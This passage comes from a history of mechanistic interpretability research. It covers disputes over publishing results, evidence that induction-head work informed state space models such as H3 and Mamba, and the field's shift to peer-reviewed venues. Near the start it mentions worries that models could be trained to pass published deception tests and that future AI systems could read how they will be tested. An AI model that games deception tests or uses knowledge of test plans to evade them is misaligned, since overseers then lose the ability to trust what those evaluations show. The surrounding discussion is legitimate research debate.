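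They also worried that a few results would have most of the impact. Someone who had safely published five minor findings would have learned little about the risk of publishing a major one, and nobody can withdraw a result once others have read it. Companies might also train models to pass published tests for deception, and future AI systems might read how people planned to test them.

Hobbhahn and Chan advised researchers to show a basic insight into how networks work to a few trusted people before sharing it more widely. They thought finding one more circuit carried very little risk, and they told beginners not to worry about a first project done without a mentor.

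### The replies

Nanda agreed that a result could directly help people build stronger models, but thought that trying to predict every indirect effect would paralyse researchers. He wanted a large field that included academics, and accepted that some of them would be excited about making AI more capable. He thought the choice of what to study mattered more than the choice of what to publish, since most research that would be harmful to publish is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, made a similar point and added that making a model easier to interpret usually makes it perform worse.

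Lucius Bushnaq took the worry more seriously because he expected interpretability to need far deeper understanding before it could detect deception. He suggested a rough standard, which was that researchers should be able to write a program by hand that works about as well as GPT-2. Anyone who could do that could probably design much better models. He wanted groups to agree on confidentiality rules before they made such discoveries.

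Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, favoured a large community that shared research freely among its members but not with the rest of the world. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, he said his main aim was to keep people willing to discuss the trade-off. His proposal would have kept some benefits of openness but depended on a level of trust few groups had. Asked how keeping research within a "local cluster" could work, a supporter of the idea mostly suggested keeping it inside a single research group, which would leave independent researchers with nobody to share their work with.

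### Did interpretability speed up AI?

The best evidence that it did involves induction heads. In a transformer, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State space models instead carry forward a running summary of the text. Doubling the length only slightly more than doubles their computation, but they were worse than transformers at language.

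*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, first released in December 2022, reports that state space models struggled on small artificial tasks that required them to recall earlier tokens and compare tokens with each other, the abilities an induction head needs. It introduces a new model, H3, designed to do both. The paper cites Anthropic's work on induction heads as an inspiration, as does the paper on Hyena, a later design that built on H3.

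Chan was not very worried by this. In the discussion of *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, he said he knew of no such design that had improved the leading models, and that most attempts to build extra structure into networks stop helping as models grow. He admitted that one exception could matter a great deal. Another participant argued that more people had still tried to use interpretability to improve models' abilities than to make them safer, and recommended studying models' values instead of their general workings.

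Chan became less confident in March 2024, after the release of Mamba, a newer state space model. It matched good transformers trained with the same amount of computation and ran much more efficiently. The Mamba paper also cited the work on induction heads. Chan now considered this line of research the strongest evidence that interpretability could speed up AI. He still doubted that interpretability deserved much of the credit, because researchers had tested models on toy tasks long before Anthropic did and might have found the same weakness anyway.

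Anthropic's paper helped people who were designing new kinds of language model, but it is unknown how much sooner their designs arrived as a result. By 2025 some researchers were presenting this as a success, though Hobbhahn and Chan had treated it as a possible harm. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) tries to win over sceptics by citing H3 as evidence that interpretability leads to better models, and he urges the field to produce more such improvements. He wrote the piece for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, and posted his draft publicly to start a wider discussion.

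### The move to peer review

Two of the field's first conference papers, the grokking study and Redwood's study of indirect objects, appeared in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The same conference accepted *Hungry Hungry Hippos*.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers were slow to approach NLP venues. At the end of 2023, BlackboxNLP invited some of them to join a panel, which discussed the division between the two communities. Nanda conceded that his colleagues had begun submitting to general machine-learning conferences but not to the NLP venues that specialised in the same questions. One obstacle was NLP conferences' rules on posting papers online before review, which had been relaxed by 2024.

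In July 2024 the field had its own workshop at ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* called it the first academic workshop on the subject, which is true only if you don't count BlackboxNLP's six earlier meetings. The organisers included Nanda, Chan and Tegmark as well as Geva and Geiger. They invited negative results, software and opinion pieces alongside ordinary papers, so authors could keep some of the freedom they had on the forums. The workshop used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. Its papers were "non-archival", meaning authors could still submit them to a conference or journal afterwards.

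David Bau, Tegmark and four others also organised the New England Mechanistic Interpretability workshops, whose speakers included established NLP researchers. In 2025 ICML had an Actionable Interpretability Workshop, where authors could present papers without a second review if the main conference had already accepted them.

Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that more than 600 people attended the second workshop on the subject, at NeurIPS in 2025. They planned the third, at ICML in Seoul in July 2026, around the disagreement between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. Authors had until 8 May to submit and were due to hear back by 12 June, which is quick for formal review, though slower than posting on a forum.

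### What still appears outside review

Some important work now also goes through journals. Sharkey and colleagues published their review of open problems in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025. But many influential results still don't. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use colours to show which of the works they cite are formally published. They cite seven works in their summary of the main steps in language model research up to mid-2024. Two of these, Anthropic's papers on induction heads and on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, have never appeared in a journal or conference.

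Seven works are too few to estimate a percentage for the whole field, and counting papers understates how much Anthropic's unreviewed work matters. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that Anthropic's publications often set the direction for others, as its work on sparse autoencoders did. The debate over whether to pursue full understanding has also taken place mainly in online essays, including Nanda's in favor of a pragmatic approach and Leo Gao's in favor of an ambitious one.

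"Unreviewed" is also a broad category. Barez and colleagues include workshop papers in it, although many have been through double-blind review, and they note that large organisations may check their own work thoroughly. Redwood's unreleased study of "is" and "was" is harder to assess than any work in this category.

Formal publication doesn't guarantee that results are comparable. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026), Lan, Oozeer and colleagues describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods differed too much for a direct comparison. Lan and colleagues want researchers to keep reviewing experiments together after publication and to develop shared guidelines from what they find.
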